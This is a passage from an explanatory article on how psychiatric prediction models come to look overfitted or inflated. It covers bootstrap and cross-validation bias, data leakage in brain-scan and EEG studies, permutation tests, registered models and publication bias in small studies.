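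The clearest psychiatric comparison comes from Huang, Ribeiro and Franklin (2020), in *The Differences Between Individuals Engaging in Nonsuicidal Self-Injury and Suicide Attempt*. They recruited 954 people from online forums and used 33 variables to distinguish the 635 who had attempted suicide from the 319 who had only injured themselves without suicidal intent. For logistic regression, cross-validation and the bootstrap both gave an AUC of 0.73. For a random forest, cross-validation gave 0.72 and the bootstrap gave 0.89. They had no outside sample to check the result, but the forest's higher bootstrap AUC was almost certainly due to memorised participants. When they removed its five most important variables, the bootstrap AUC fell only to 0.84. Huang and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that many different combinations of factors can separate the two groups. However, a forest that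 had memorised participants would give the same result, because the remaining variables would still be enough to identify them.

A regression with a few coefficients cannot store individual outcomes, so including a patient in the resample makes little difference to that patient's prediction. With only three to five events per variable it does make a difference, and Iba and colleagues suspect that overlap causes the bias they found there too. A large number of patients does not prevent the problem by itself. Coley and colleagues also blame the overlap, although they did not design their study to separate its effect from that of the rarity of suicide or the number of predictors. The trees in their full-data forest stopped splitting at groups of 50,000 visits or more. At 24 suicides per 100,000 visits, even a group of 50,000 contains only about 12 suicides, few enough for a tree to fit by chance.

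Some versions of the bootstrap make use of the 37% of patients whom each resample leaves out. The .632 estimator combines their results with apparent performance:

0.368 × apparent performance + 0.632 × performance in left-out patients

For the copying rule this gives 68.4%, which is closer than 81.6% to the correct 50%. The .632+ estimator gives the left-out patients more weight as overfitting becomes more severe, and for this rule it gives 50%. In Iba and colleagues' simulations it usually had the smallest bias in small samples, but its estimates varied more, particularly for penalised regression. It still includes some apparent performance whenever the model has learned anything real, and Coley and colleagues suspect that it too could be optimistic for their random forest. A simpler solution is to test each bootstrap model only on patients outside its resample. *Prospective Validation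 of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* describes a random forest for predicting suicide attempts whose developers tested every bootstrap model on a true holdout set.

For a regression with about ten or more events per variable, the bootstrap and repeated cross-validation are both good choices, provided the developers repeat every step of model building in each resample. With fewer events, the bootstrap tends to be a little too favourable and no method is precise. For random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, cross-validation is safer, and it should be nested if the developers tuned the model. A single split makes sense mainly when the dataset is enormous and training is slow. Even with millions of visits, Coley and colleagues' held-out half gave a confidence interval 36% wider than cross-validation did. It is useful to run both the bootstrap and cross-validation,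 because a gap like the one between 0.89 and 0.72 strongly suggests memorisation.

### Learning curves and the calibration slope

Developers can use a learning curve to judge whether recruiting more patients would help, which they can't judge from a corrected AUC. To draw one, they train the model on increasing numbers of patients and plot its performance in the training data and in held-out patients. The formulas given earlier for least-squares regression produce the following curve for a model with 50 predictors. Errors are in units of σ², the variation that the predictors cannot explain.

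| Patients | Training error | Error in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

At 200 patients, error in new patients is far above training error but falling fast, so recruiting more people would help. At 1,000, the two errors are nearly equal, and only better predictors or better labels could improve the model much. Developers can't tell from the learning curve which of the two is needed, because noisy labels and weak predictors both make it level off early. If a random forest fits its training data almost perfectly at any sample size, the gap between the two errors is not very informative, and developers should check whether performance in held-out patients is still improving as patients are added.

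Coley and colleagues' results form a two-point learning curve. Doubling the training data left the later AUC at 0.81, so more visits of the same kind would probably not have improved this random forest much.

The calibration slope adds information about the size of the predicted risks, but only after correction. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* that the apparent slope of an ordinary logistic regression is always exactly 1, even if every predictor is noise, because the fitting procedure forces it to be. Each bootstrap model also has a slope of exactly 1 in its own resample, so the corrected slope is the average slope of the bootstrap models in the original data. Developers can multiply the model's coefficients by this average to make its predictions less extreme.

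A model can have a high AUC and still have a poor calibration slope. The stroke study *Interpretable machine learning–based prediction of 90-day mortality after endovascular treatment* includes a lasso regression with a corrected AUC of at least 0.87 but a corrected slope of only 0.65. If the intercept were zero, a predicted risk of 80% would correspond to an actual risk of about 71%.

These corrected figures are themselves uncertain, and the usual confidence intervals can understate that uncertainty. Takano and colleagues distinguish the performance of the one model a team will publish from the average performance of all the models the team might have built from other samples of the same size. Clinicians need to know about the published model, but two common bootstrap methods produce intervals for the average. In simulations, one of these methods gave calibration intervals that excluded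 the published model's true value far too often, even with larger samples. Takano and colleagues propose intervals for the published model, which require drawing further resamples within each resample.

### Other populations and shared errors

Internal validation can underestimate a model's error in a different population, as Costa and colleagues show with models that predict pregnant women's scores on a 30-point depression questionnaire. With a random split, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was 5.31 to 5.40 points, depending on the type of model. It was 5.42 to 5.45 when they trained on women surveyed before November 2020 and tested on those surveyed afterwards, and 5.49 to 5.60 when they trained on Western and Central European countries and tested on South America, Israel and Turkey. The choice of test patients affected the error more than the choice of model did, although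 the differences are small and a single random split can give a low error by chance.

Teams with data from several hospitals or regions can approximate an external test with internal-external cross-validation, which holds out one whole hospital, region or study at a time. Collins and colleagues describe a COVID-19 model whose developers used data from 74,944 patients, held out each of nine British regions in turn, and found c-indexes between 0.75 and 0.77. These results are good evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well across those regions, but they don't show how it would perform in another country or after treatment has changed.

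Errors that the training and test labels share, such as the OCD misdiagnoses described earlier, are harder to find. Holding out a whole hospital exposes them only if its doctors diagnose differently. Otherwise, someone has to diagnose some patients again by a better method.

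## How can a model pass these tests and still be overfitted?

Cross-validation can mislead if leakage gives the model information during training that it would not have about a new patient. Some leaks hide overfitting because the chance patterns the model fitted are also present in the test data. This happens when developers choose predictors using all the patients, or put one person's recordings on both sides of a split. Other leaks produce a high score without any overfitting. A predictor that exists because of the diagnosis, or that measures the same thing as the outcome, will still match the label in new patients, but the prediction comes too late or adds little. Even without these leaks, a team can overfit to its validation data by trying many models and reporting the best.

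### Choosing predictors on everyone

In the previous section's example, a team reached 65% accuracy on a coin-flip outcome by picking the best of 200 predictors before cross-validation. Brain scans offer far more predictors to pick from. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) introduced leaks into analyses of real scans to measure the leaks' effects. The scans recorded brain activity at rest. Each person had 35,778 predictors, which were the correlations in activity between each pair of 268 brain regions.

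Their main dataset contained between 424 and 605 young people, depending on the outcome. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, the researchers kept the 5% of predictors most related to the outcome and fitted a penalised regression. They chose these predictors using data from only the training participants in the correct version and from all participants in the leaky version. In another leaky version, 20% of the participants appeared in the data twice, as can happen when files are merged carelessly. The table shows the approximate correlation between predicted and actual scores.

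| Outcome | No leak | Predictors chosen on everyone | 20% of people duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Reasoning test | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The scans contained almost no usable information about attention problems, but choosing predictors using all participants, including those in the test set, made the attention model look more accurate than the reasoning model built without this leak. The leak barely changed the apparent accuracy of the age model because the scans contained a strong real signal about age. Psychiatric outcomes usually resemble attention problems more than age in how weakly scans predict them, so this leak is especially dangerous in psychiatry. It did the least harm in the largest of the four datasets, which had nearly 8,000 children, because chance correlations are smaller in large samples.

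Other leaks had little effect or lowered the scores. When the researchers removed the influence of background variables using all the participants together, the correlations fell by 0.02 to 0.09. Putting relatives on both sides of the split added at most 0.02 in the full datasets and 0.04 in a sample of only twins. These are typical values from many repetitions, however. In samples of 100 people from one dataset, putting relatives on both sides changed the result of a single cross-validation by between −0.34 and +0.25, so researchers with a small sample cannot assume that a leak is harmless.

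In 2017, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper that used brain scans to identify young people with suicidal thoughts. Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) reports that Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania spent a month trying to reproduce the result, at first assuming that the mistake was his own. He wrote to the authors about possible leakage in April 2020, and he and Timothy Verstynen of Carnegie Mellon University later submitted a formal critique. According to the retraction notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023), the authors confirmed while revising their reply "that their method was indeed flawed", and they retracted the paper in 2023. Rosenblatt and colleagues write that the model had no predictive power once the critics removed the leak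 from predictor selection. Other papers had cited the retracted paper 254 times.

The same mistake can be less obvious. In an example from Rosenblatt and colleagues, a team compares two groups across the whole dataset, finds the brain networks that differ, and builds a model from those networks. Even if the team then cross-validates the model correctly, the test participants' data have already influenced the choice of predictors. The model is overfitted because some predictors were selected only for chance differences that new patients will not share.

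### Recognising people instead of illness

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers often cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate observation. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* explains that segments from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, so a neural network can learn each person's distinctive pattern and associate it with their diagnosis. If the researchers split the segments at random, nearly everyone in the test set is also in the training set, and the network can get the diagnosis right just by recognising the person.

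Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with four imaginary people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed separates the groups poorly, so a model tested on someone it has never seen is right about half the time. But if each person contributes ten recordings and the researchers split those at random between training and testing, the model reaches 100% accuracy by learning each person's speed, for example that 0.4 metres per second means a particular healthy person.

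Saeb and colleagues also compared the two ways of splitting on real data, using 10,299 smartphone recordings of 30 people doing activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. When whole people were held out, a random forest misidentified the activity in 27% of recordings if the data included only two people, and in about 7% if they included all 30 and each fold held out one. When recordings were split at random, the error was about 2% regardless of the number of people. Every participant performed every activity, so recognising the person did not reveal the activity. In a diagnostic study, all of one person's recordings have the same label, so recognising the person reveals the diagnosis and the leak could be worse.

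Their simulation of a diagnostic study had between 4 and 32 people with 100 recordings each, and they tested every model on ten more simulated people. Holding out whole people gave an error estimate close to the true error, while splitting recordings at random gave one that was much too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart. Baygin and colleagues simulated 30 people with 20 EEG-like segments each. Accuracy was 97.0% when they split the segments at random and 71.0% when they held out one person at a time.

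Schizophrenia research shows a similar pattern. *Configurable Modular EEG Classification Framework with Multiscale Features and Ensemble Learning* reports accuracies of 82% and 77% in two datasets when the researchers tested on people left out of training, whereas earlier studies often reported more than 90%. The methods also differed in other ways, so the split may not explain the whole gap. But Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, estimate that about 65% of published studies in this area made errors such as splitting by segment or selecting predictors before the split. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and Parkinson's disease, points out that better networks do not fix the problem.

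The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how clinicians will use the model. Saeb and colleagues accept recordings from the same person in both sets if the aim is to predict the future state of a patient the model was trained on, provided that the training recordings come first. For diagnosing new patients, they want everyone in the test set to be absent from the training set. M. A. Little objects in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by person does not fix the underlying confounding between identity and diagnosis in the data. Little is right that the split does not fix the model, since a flexible model trained on many recordings from few people can still memorise those people. Unlike random splitting, though, splitting by person reveals the resulting failure.

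In very small studies, even holding out one person at a time can leak the label, because the balance of outcomes among the remaining patients depends on the held-out person's outcome. This biased the leave-one-out AUC downward in the previous section, but a model whose predictions shifted with the balance in the opposite direction would look better than it is. *Fusion techniques of time frequency-based images to predict the outcome of rTMS* (2026) used EEG to predict whether 15 patients with depression would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain. The researchers avoided the problem by using three folds, each with three responders and two non-responders, so the balance never changed.

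### Predictors that exist because of the diagnosis

A model that detects bipolar disorder from health records might use lithium prescriptions as a predictor. Psychiatrists often prescribe lithium after diagnosing bipolar disorder, so this will predict the diagnosis very well in the training data and in every held-out fold. It will also work in another hospital's old records. The model will fail only when a psychiatrist uses it at a first appointment, before anyone has diagnosed the disorder or prescribed lithium.

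The link between lithium and bipolar disorder is real and recurs in new patients, so this is not overfitting, and more data or a simpler model would not help. Developers have to filter out such predictors by date, as Costa and colleagues did with their data on pregnancy.

Timestamps do not reveal every case. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) analysed data from wrist-worn activity monitors on 23 people with depression and 32 controls. Five of the 23 were hospital inpatients, so a model could have detected ward routine instead of depression. The patients had also worn the monitors for fewer days on average than the controls (17.1 against 22.7), so a model could have used anything related to recording length to identify them. Excluding the inpatients changed the AUC only from 0.928 to 0.927, while matching the groups on recording length lowered it to 0.890. Neither difference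 seems to explain most of the result, but other differences between patients and controls might.

### Predictors that restate the outcome

A questionnaire can also predict an outcome because both measure much the same thing. Dehghan and Ashrafi examined this in 886 medical students at the University of Lausanne (*Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2026). The outcome was an index from 0 to 100 that combined three burnout scales with a depression scale. The predictors included age, satisfaction with health, and trait anxiety (a general tendency to feel anxious). A penalised regression accounted for 41% of the variation in the index among held-out students, and trait anxiety was by far the most important predictor.

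But trait anxiety had a correlation of 0.72 with the depression scale, which was part of the outcome. Dehghan and Ashrafi tested how much of the model's performance depended on this overlap. They first refitted the model using only the part of each student's anxiety score that the depression score could not explain as the predictor. In a separate test, they used only the part of the burnout scales that the depression score could not explain as the outcome.

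| Version | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Original model | 41.4% |
| Depression scale left out of the outcome | 30.3% |
| Anxiety score with its link to depression removed | 15.6% |
| Burnout scales with their link to depression removed | 1.6% |

The original model was not overfitted. Without refitting, a reduced version with seven predictors explained between 39% and 49% of the variation in three surveys of medical students and in 701 students from other faculties, which it could not have done if it had relied on chance patterns. The model transferred because anxiety and depression scores go together in all these groups, which came from one university and filled in the same questionnaires. The successful transfer therefore does not prove that the model found a risk pattern specific to burnout.

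It is harder to say how much of the lost performance was artificial. Dehghan and Ashrafi acknowledge that anxiety and depression really do occur together, and their adjustment removes that connection along with any overlap between the questionnaires. The 15.6% is therefore how much the model can explain without information that the depression questionnaire would have supplied anyway, not the model's true performance. The researchers propose measuring the predictors at the start of a year and burnout at the end, which would at least make the model predict something that had not yet happened.

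In the extreme case, the predictors determine the label completely. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, found this in two autism screening datasets, one of 1,054 toddlers and one of 704 adults. In every record, the label was positive exactly when the person's answers to ten questions added up to at least four for toddlers or seven for adults. A classifier trained on the ten answers can reproduce the labels by learning this sum and cutoff, so accuracies near 100% on these datasets are no evidence that it can detect autism.

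Those questionnaires were part of a larger analysis that also used brain scans from 871 people at 17 sites and had a balanced accuracy of 0.999. Ubaida and colleagues removed the data leakage from this analysis in stages.

| Stage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| As originally reported | 0.999 |
| Questionnaires removed | 0.637 |
| Real model outputs used throughout, and no choosing of models on the test site | 0.557 |
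| Models combined without using the test site, and a better system reported | 0.646 |
| Scanner differences corrected without using the test site | 0.632 |

The second stage removed an especially blatant error in the code, which had generated some of its "predictions" from the true labels. Performance rose at the next stage because the researchers switched models, so the rise does not show that closing a leak improves performance. The share attributed to each leak also depends on the order in which the researchers closed them.

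Rosenblatt and colleagues found almost no benefit from including test participants when correcting for scanner differences, while Ubaida and colleagues found that it raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 for some models. The results probably differ partly because Ubaida and colleagues held out whole sites. In an ordinary random split, the training data already include people from every scanner, so the test participants add little to the correction. Ubaida and colleagues may also have overestimated the benefit, because their leak-free version did not correct the held-out site's data.

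The audit also produced direct evidence of memorisation. The researchers trained a neural network on half of the participants, then used its output probabilities to predict who had been in that half, with an AUC of 0.71. The same network distinguished autistic from non-autistic people in the other half with an AUC of only 0.61.

### Trying many models and reporting the best

The optimism that comes from tuning can also build up over a whole project, even if no individual step leaks, because every decision based on the same validation patients selects partly for luck. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, call this validation overfitting and derive a limit on its average size:

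average optimism ≤ s × √(2 × ln M)

Here M is the number of results the team has looked at, ln is the natural logarithm, and s measures how much each result varies by chance. The formula assumes that this variation has no unusually long tails. Pintelas and Livieris's derivation gives a maximum for the growth in optimism, although they describe it as a minimum. Correlation between the results makes the actual growth smaller.

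For accuracy measured in 90 patients, s is about 5.3 percentage points, so the upper limit on average optimism is about 11 points after ten looks and 20 points after 1,000. A team can easily reach 1,000 looks by training 20 networks and checking each one 50 times during training. But going from ten looks to 1,000 less than doubles the limit, and quadrupling the number of validation patients would halve it, so small validation sets are at least as much of a problem as long searches.

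The model that scores best on the validation patients may be a reasonable one with an inflated score, or its settings may fit chance features of those patients, so that it does worse on new patients than a model the team rejected. Nested cross-validation accounts for choices made inside its loops, but not for a researcher running it on eight pipelines (full sequences of steps from raw data to prediction) and publishing the best result.

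### Counting people, and repeating the search

Alve simulated studies in which there was no real effect, to measure how often different statistical tests gave false positives. Each simulated person contributed between 8 and 30 time windows, as someone wearing an activity monitor might, and windows from the same person were very similar. All the tests used the same cross-validation, which never divided one person's windows between the training and test data. At the usual 5% threshold, a sound test should give a false positive in about 5% of runs.

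| Test | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every window as independent | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap the windows | 67.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap the people | 15.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Permute the people's labels | 10.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The models' average AUC was close to 0.5 throughout, which is near chance. The false positives arose because treating windows from the same person as independent exaggerated the certainty of the results. Forty people with 19 windows each provide 760 windows. If these were independent observations, an AUC of 0.56 would be nearly three standard errors above chance. With 40 independent people, it is well under one standard error above chance. Recruiting more people does not fix the error, because each new person adds more windows that are wrongly counted as independent.

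Bootstrapping the people is better but still gives too many false positives. Alve attributes this to the model fitting that produced each score, which the bootstrap does not repeat. A permutation test does repeat it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the complete analysis, including data cleaning, the way of drawing the folds, the tuning, the candidate pipelines and the rule for choosing between them. Run it on the real labels and record the AUC.
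2. Shuffle the labels between people, giving all the windows of one person the same new label.
3. Run the complete analysis again from the beginning on the shuffled labels, including the choice of the best pipeline, and record the new AUC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled AUCs at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the predictors are unrelated to the labels, the real labels are one more arbitrary arrangement, and their AUC is equally likely to take any rank. The added 1 counts the real arrangement. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

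A permutation test can give too many false positives if researchers choose the best of several pipelines on the real labels and repeat only that pipeline on the shuffled ones. This shortcut compares the best of several results with results that weren't selected that way. The full procedure repeats the selection each time the labels are shuffled. Alve tested both in simulations with 40 people and no real effect. With four candidate pipelines, the shortcut gave false positives in 10% of runs and the full procedure in 3.3%. With eight, the figures were 24% and 4%. The significance threshold with eight candidates was an AUC of 0.667 under the shortcut and 0.719 under the full procedure, so an AUC of 0.70 would have been significant only under the shortcut.

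These rates are rough because Alve ran only 25 to 30 simulations for each number of candidates, so 24% and 4% correspond to 6 and 1 false positives in 25 runs. There is good theoretical reason to expect a difference in this direction, but its exact size is uncertain. The permutation test is also somewhat less sensitive in small studies. With 20 people and a real effect, it detected the effect in 25% of runs, compared with 37.5% for bootstrapping the people, although the bootstrap also produces more false positives. With 80 people, the two detection rates were almost equal, at 92.5% and 95%.

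Alve then applied the test to two real cohorts. The first had activity-monitor data from 55 people, divided into 788 seven-day windows, and the model's AUC was 0.928. None of 201 shuffles matched it, which gives a p-value of 0.005. With the inpatients excluded, the p-value was 0.009. The second cohort had smartphone data from 38 students, seven of whom scored above a cut-off for depression at the end of term. It had more windows (1,938), but the AUC was only 0.636. Nine of 57 shuffles did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 0.17, and the model identified only one of the seven students.

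The second result does not show that smartphone data are useless, because there were so few depressed students. The AUC also depended heavily on how the students were divided into folds. It varied by 0.19 across six divisions, compared with 0.10 across 23 divisions of the activity data. A team that tried several divisions and reported the best result could have published a respectable AUC.

These p-values come from tests that repeated a single pipeline, which Alve had specified in advance, rather than the full search. Alve repeated the full search for only 23 shuffles, and only on the activity data. No shuffle matched the real result, but with 23 shuffles the p-value cannot be lower than 1/24, or 0.042. The real-data evidence for the full procedure is therefore limited, mainly because each shuffle requires so much computing.

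The test also works only if the whole analysis is repeated after each shuffle. An earlier version of Alve's analysis drew the folds so that each had a similar share of depressed people, then kept those folds after shuffling the labels. The average shuffled AUC was 0.471 instead of about 0.5, which made the real result look slightly more significant than it was. Redrawing the folds after every shuffle corrected this. Shuffling can't account for choices a researcher made after seeing earlier results and then left out of the written procedure. It also can't expose a predictor like lithium. Shuffling breaks the link between lithium and the diagnosis just as it breaks any other, so a low p-value shows that the predictors and labels are related but not why.

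### Training on false labels

Shuffling the labels can also reveal whether high accuracy comes from recognising individuals. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) proposes retraining a model on deliberately false labels, assigned by person or specimen. If accuracy stays high, the model can score well without a real connection between the data and the labels. In an EEG study that had split segments at random, a team could shuffle the diagnoses among people and repeat the analysis. A network that had been recognising people would learn the false diagnoses as easily as the true ones.

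In the clearest demonstration, researchers labelled handwritten digits from 0 to 4 "treated" and from 5 to 9 "untreated", and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. Before they applied any treatment, the network was already 98.5% accurate because it could recognise each digit and remember its group. It did about as well when they assigned the digits to groups at random, so the p-value was 0.91. When they rotated the treated digits by about 10 degrees, which created a real difference between the groups, accuracy rose only to 99.7% but the p-value fell to 0.008.

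A high p-value can also mean that the model is poorly suited to finding a signal that exists. A second type of network, for example, gave a p-value of 0.34 even with a rotation of 45 degrees. The number of independent specimens also limits how low the p-value can be. In one test on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, a model was 80% accurate with a p-value of 0.80, but the data came from only five strains. Five strains can be divided into a group of two and a group of three in only ten ways, so no model could have achieved a p-value below 0.10. Wadduwage and colleagues did not test psychiatric data, where the classes overlap more and any real signal is likely to be weaker.

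### Registering a frozen model

The safest way to keep test patients' data from influencing a model is to finish the model before recruiting them. In *External validation of machine learning models*, Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers explore freely while developing a model, publicly deposit the finished version with all its coefficients and data processing steps, and only then collect the data for the final test. Gallitto and colleagues call the deposited version a registered model. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting any data, suits this work less well because developers cannot know in advance which settings will work best.

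A team with a fixed recruitment budget must still decide when to stop developing. More patients for training usually make a better model but leave fewer for testing it. Gallitto and colleagues leave the decision open and let the incoming data settle it. The team retrains the model as patients arrive, for example after every ten, and estimates its performance by cross-validation. Once a minimum number have enrolled, it stops when any of these conditions applies:

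- further training would bring too little improvement, judging by the learning curve;
- the estimated chance that the remaining patients will give a statistically significant test result has fallen to a chosen level, such as 80%;
- only the minimum number of test patients remains.

The researchers simulated this on four existing datasets, including brain scans from 866 people with and without autism. With 400 people in total, the rule assigned 41% to development and 59% to testing, and the model was 62.6% accurate in the test. With 599 people, it assigned 82% to development, and accuracy was 65.5%. Both results were statistically significant, and neither was lower than the accuracy estimated during development. Reserving a fixed 10% for testing often gave inconclusive results, especially when the total was small. The adaptive rule also gave an inconclusive result when the researchers predicted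 age from the scans of 49 people (p = 0.07).

In these simulations, the test participants were a random remainder of the same dataset, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a different clinic. The stopping rule is also designed only to achieve a better-than-chance result, which is a low standard for clinical use. Gallitto and colleagues suggest that teams who need a precise estimate of performance could instead stop based on the expected width of the confidence interval.

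Registration protects against information leaking from the test patients and against undisclosed searching, but a registered model can still pass for the wrong reason. The Lausanne burnout model would probably have passed a registered test on new students at the same university, because their anxiety and depression scores would have been correlated too.

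## Why do small psychiatric studies report the highest accuracy?

Across published psychiatric studies, accuracy falls as the number of participants rises, even though training a model on more patients should make it better, or at least no worse, because chance patterns carry less weight in a larger sample. In a 2018 competition, 49 teams built models that used brain scans to distinguish patients with depression from healthy volunteers. The data came from 2,240 people, and the models were between 60% and 65% accurate on a large independent test set. Many smaller studies had reported accuracies of 80% or more.

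*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition and cites an analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu that found the same pattern in three disorders. Balanced accuracy tended to fall as sample size increased, with correlations of −0.32 for depression, −0.34 for schizophrenia and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem* (Winter, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) cites another large sample, of more than 3,400 people in the UK Biobank, in which models based on brain structure were only 50% to 60% accurate.

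### Cutting one large study into small ones

Flint and colleagues used the competition data to simulate many teams each running a small study. They took 934 patients and 934 healthy volunteers and described each brain by the amount of grey matter at 58,255 points. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which assigns each person to a group based on a weighted sum of the predictors. With the full dataset, it was 61% accurate.

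They then drew 1,000 random samples at every size from 4 to 150 people, with equal numbers of patients and volunteers. They treated each sample as a complete small study, training and testing the classifier on it with leave-one-out cross-validation. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% in samples of 20 and from 35% to 81% in samples of 100. The scans, the method and the patient population were the same throughout, so the differences between samples of the same size came from which people were drawn.

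Average accuracy rose with sample size, as a learning curve should, and only the best results were higher in the small samples. Accuracy reached 70% in 13% of the samples of 20 and 2% of the samples of 100. Given the spread of the results, those figures suggest an average close to 50% in samples of 20 and about 57% in samples of 100, compared with 61% from the full data.

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the same people for training and testing, so this experiment could not show whether the size of the training set or the test set caused the scatter. Flint and colleagues therefore varied the two sizes separately. To study training size, they fitted models to small samples and tested them all on 300 people. To study test size, they trained one model on 1,254 people and tested it on small samples drawn from a group of 300 others.

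| What varied | Range with 20 people (standard deviation) | Range with 100 people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Both training and test data | 10% to 95% (15 points) | 35% to 81% (6 points) |
| Training data only | 32% to 69% (7 points) | 51% to 70% (3 points) |
| Test data only | 35% to 95% (10 points) | 51% to 79% (4 points) |

Small training sets sometimes produced very poor models, but never one that scored above 70% on the 300 test people. Small test sets could make an ordinary model look excellent, so the highest results came mainly from them.

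A standard formula gives almost the same figures for the test data. If a model's true accuracy is acc and a team tests it on N people, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

SD = √(acc × (1 − acc) / N)

For a true accuracy of 61%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points with 20 people and 4.9 points with 100. The experiment's figures are slightly lower because its test samples overlapped, having been drawn from a group of only 300. Adding the variance from the training data to the variance from the formula gives a combined standard deviation of 13 points for 20 people and 5.7 for 100, close to the 15 and 6 in the first row. Chance variation in the test sample accounts for about 70% of the combined variance.

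Even a test group of 300 can be misleading. The fixed model scored 70% or more on 13% of the test sets of 100, which is too often if its true accuracy is 61%. The model was probably about 65% accurate on the group of 300, which would make that group slightly easier than average. A difference of four points is not unusual, because the standard deviation of accuracy for 300 people is 2.8 points.

Flint and colleagues found the same scatter with 48 other combinations of methods, including random forests and ways of reducing the number of predictors. They also tested a dummy classifier that ignored the scans and guessed according to the proportion of patients in the training data. It too scored far above 50% in some small samples.

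The linear classifier improved very little with more training data and stopped improving at about 30 people. Flint and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's simplicity and expect more complex models to need more data. In the competition, however, deep-learning models trained on about 1,000 people did no better than simple ones. Flint and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a promising model on many more people rather than discard it because its training set was small. That advice fits a classifier whose performance levels off early, but it would be risky for a regression with few events per variable, which can be badly overfitted however well researchers test it.

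### How publication turns scatter into a trend

If researchers and journals tend to publish high accuracy estimates and leave out low ones, the published average will be too high, especially for small studies. Chance alone cannot raise the average for small studies, because it makes their estimates too low as often as too high.

Suppose many teams each build a model with a true accuracy of 61%, test it on a group in which half the people are patients, and publish only if the result is significantly better than guessing at the 5% level.

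| People tested | Correct predictions needed | Share of studies that reach this number | Average accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 15% | 78% |
| 100 | 59 | 70% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 527 | nearly 100% | 61% |

Published accuracy would fall from 78% to 61% as samples grew, even though no model was more overfitted than any other. This is an inflated estimate, one of the three explanations given at the start for a disappointing result. Even if every 20-person study had used proper cross-validation and had no leakage, their published average would still be 17 points too high.

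Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to work backwards from published results to the accuracy that models really achieve. They describe the accuracy a team obtains with n people as

accuracy = A + α × n^β + chance error

Here A is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so the middle term lowers accuracy in small samples and shrinks as n grows. The chance error has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. Its mean is positive and also proportional to 1/√n, to allow for teams that use the same test set repeatedly while improving a model. Saidi and colleagues assume that a team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is lower for larger studies. They fitted all of this to the published results to estimate the underlying learning curve.

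They checked the method on simulated data in which 20 teams chose predictors using all the participants and reported only high accuracies. The method closely recovered the true learning curve. For published studies that used brain scans to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy volunteers, it estimated an accuracy limit of 73%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 81%. A later study of 1,100 people reported 80%, which falls within the interval.

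The result for autism is less convincing. The estimated limit was 87% (80% to 93%), but a later study of 1,026 people achieved only 75%. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the later study's model could be improved, but their correction was more likely too small, because the audit of autism scans from 17 sites described earlier found a balanced accuracy of only about 64% after removing leakage. They also assume that all the studies of a disorder follow one learning curve, so their method would count any real advantage of small samples as bias.

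Funnel plots, which show each study's result against its precision, provide more direct evidence of selective publication. Without selection, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so a gap on the low side suggests that some went unpublished. Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, found significant asymmetry of this kind (p = 0.013) in studies of schizophrenia and first-episode psychosis that used scans of brain structure. An earlier analysis that pooled several kinds of scan had found none. For depression, *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a 2023 meta-analysis of scans of brain activity at rest, reports no publication bias because the test gave p = 0.07. This is weak evidence that bias was absent, particularly since sample size was significantly related to both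 sensitivity and specificity in the same studies.

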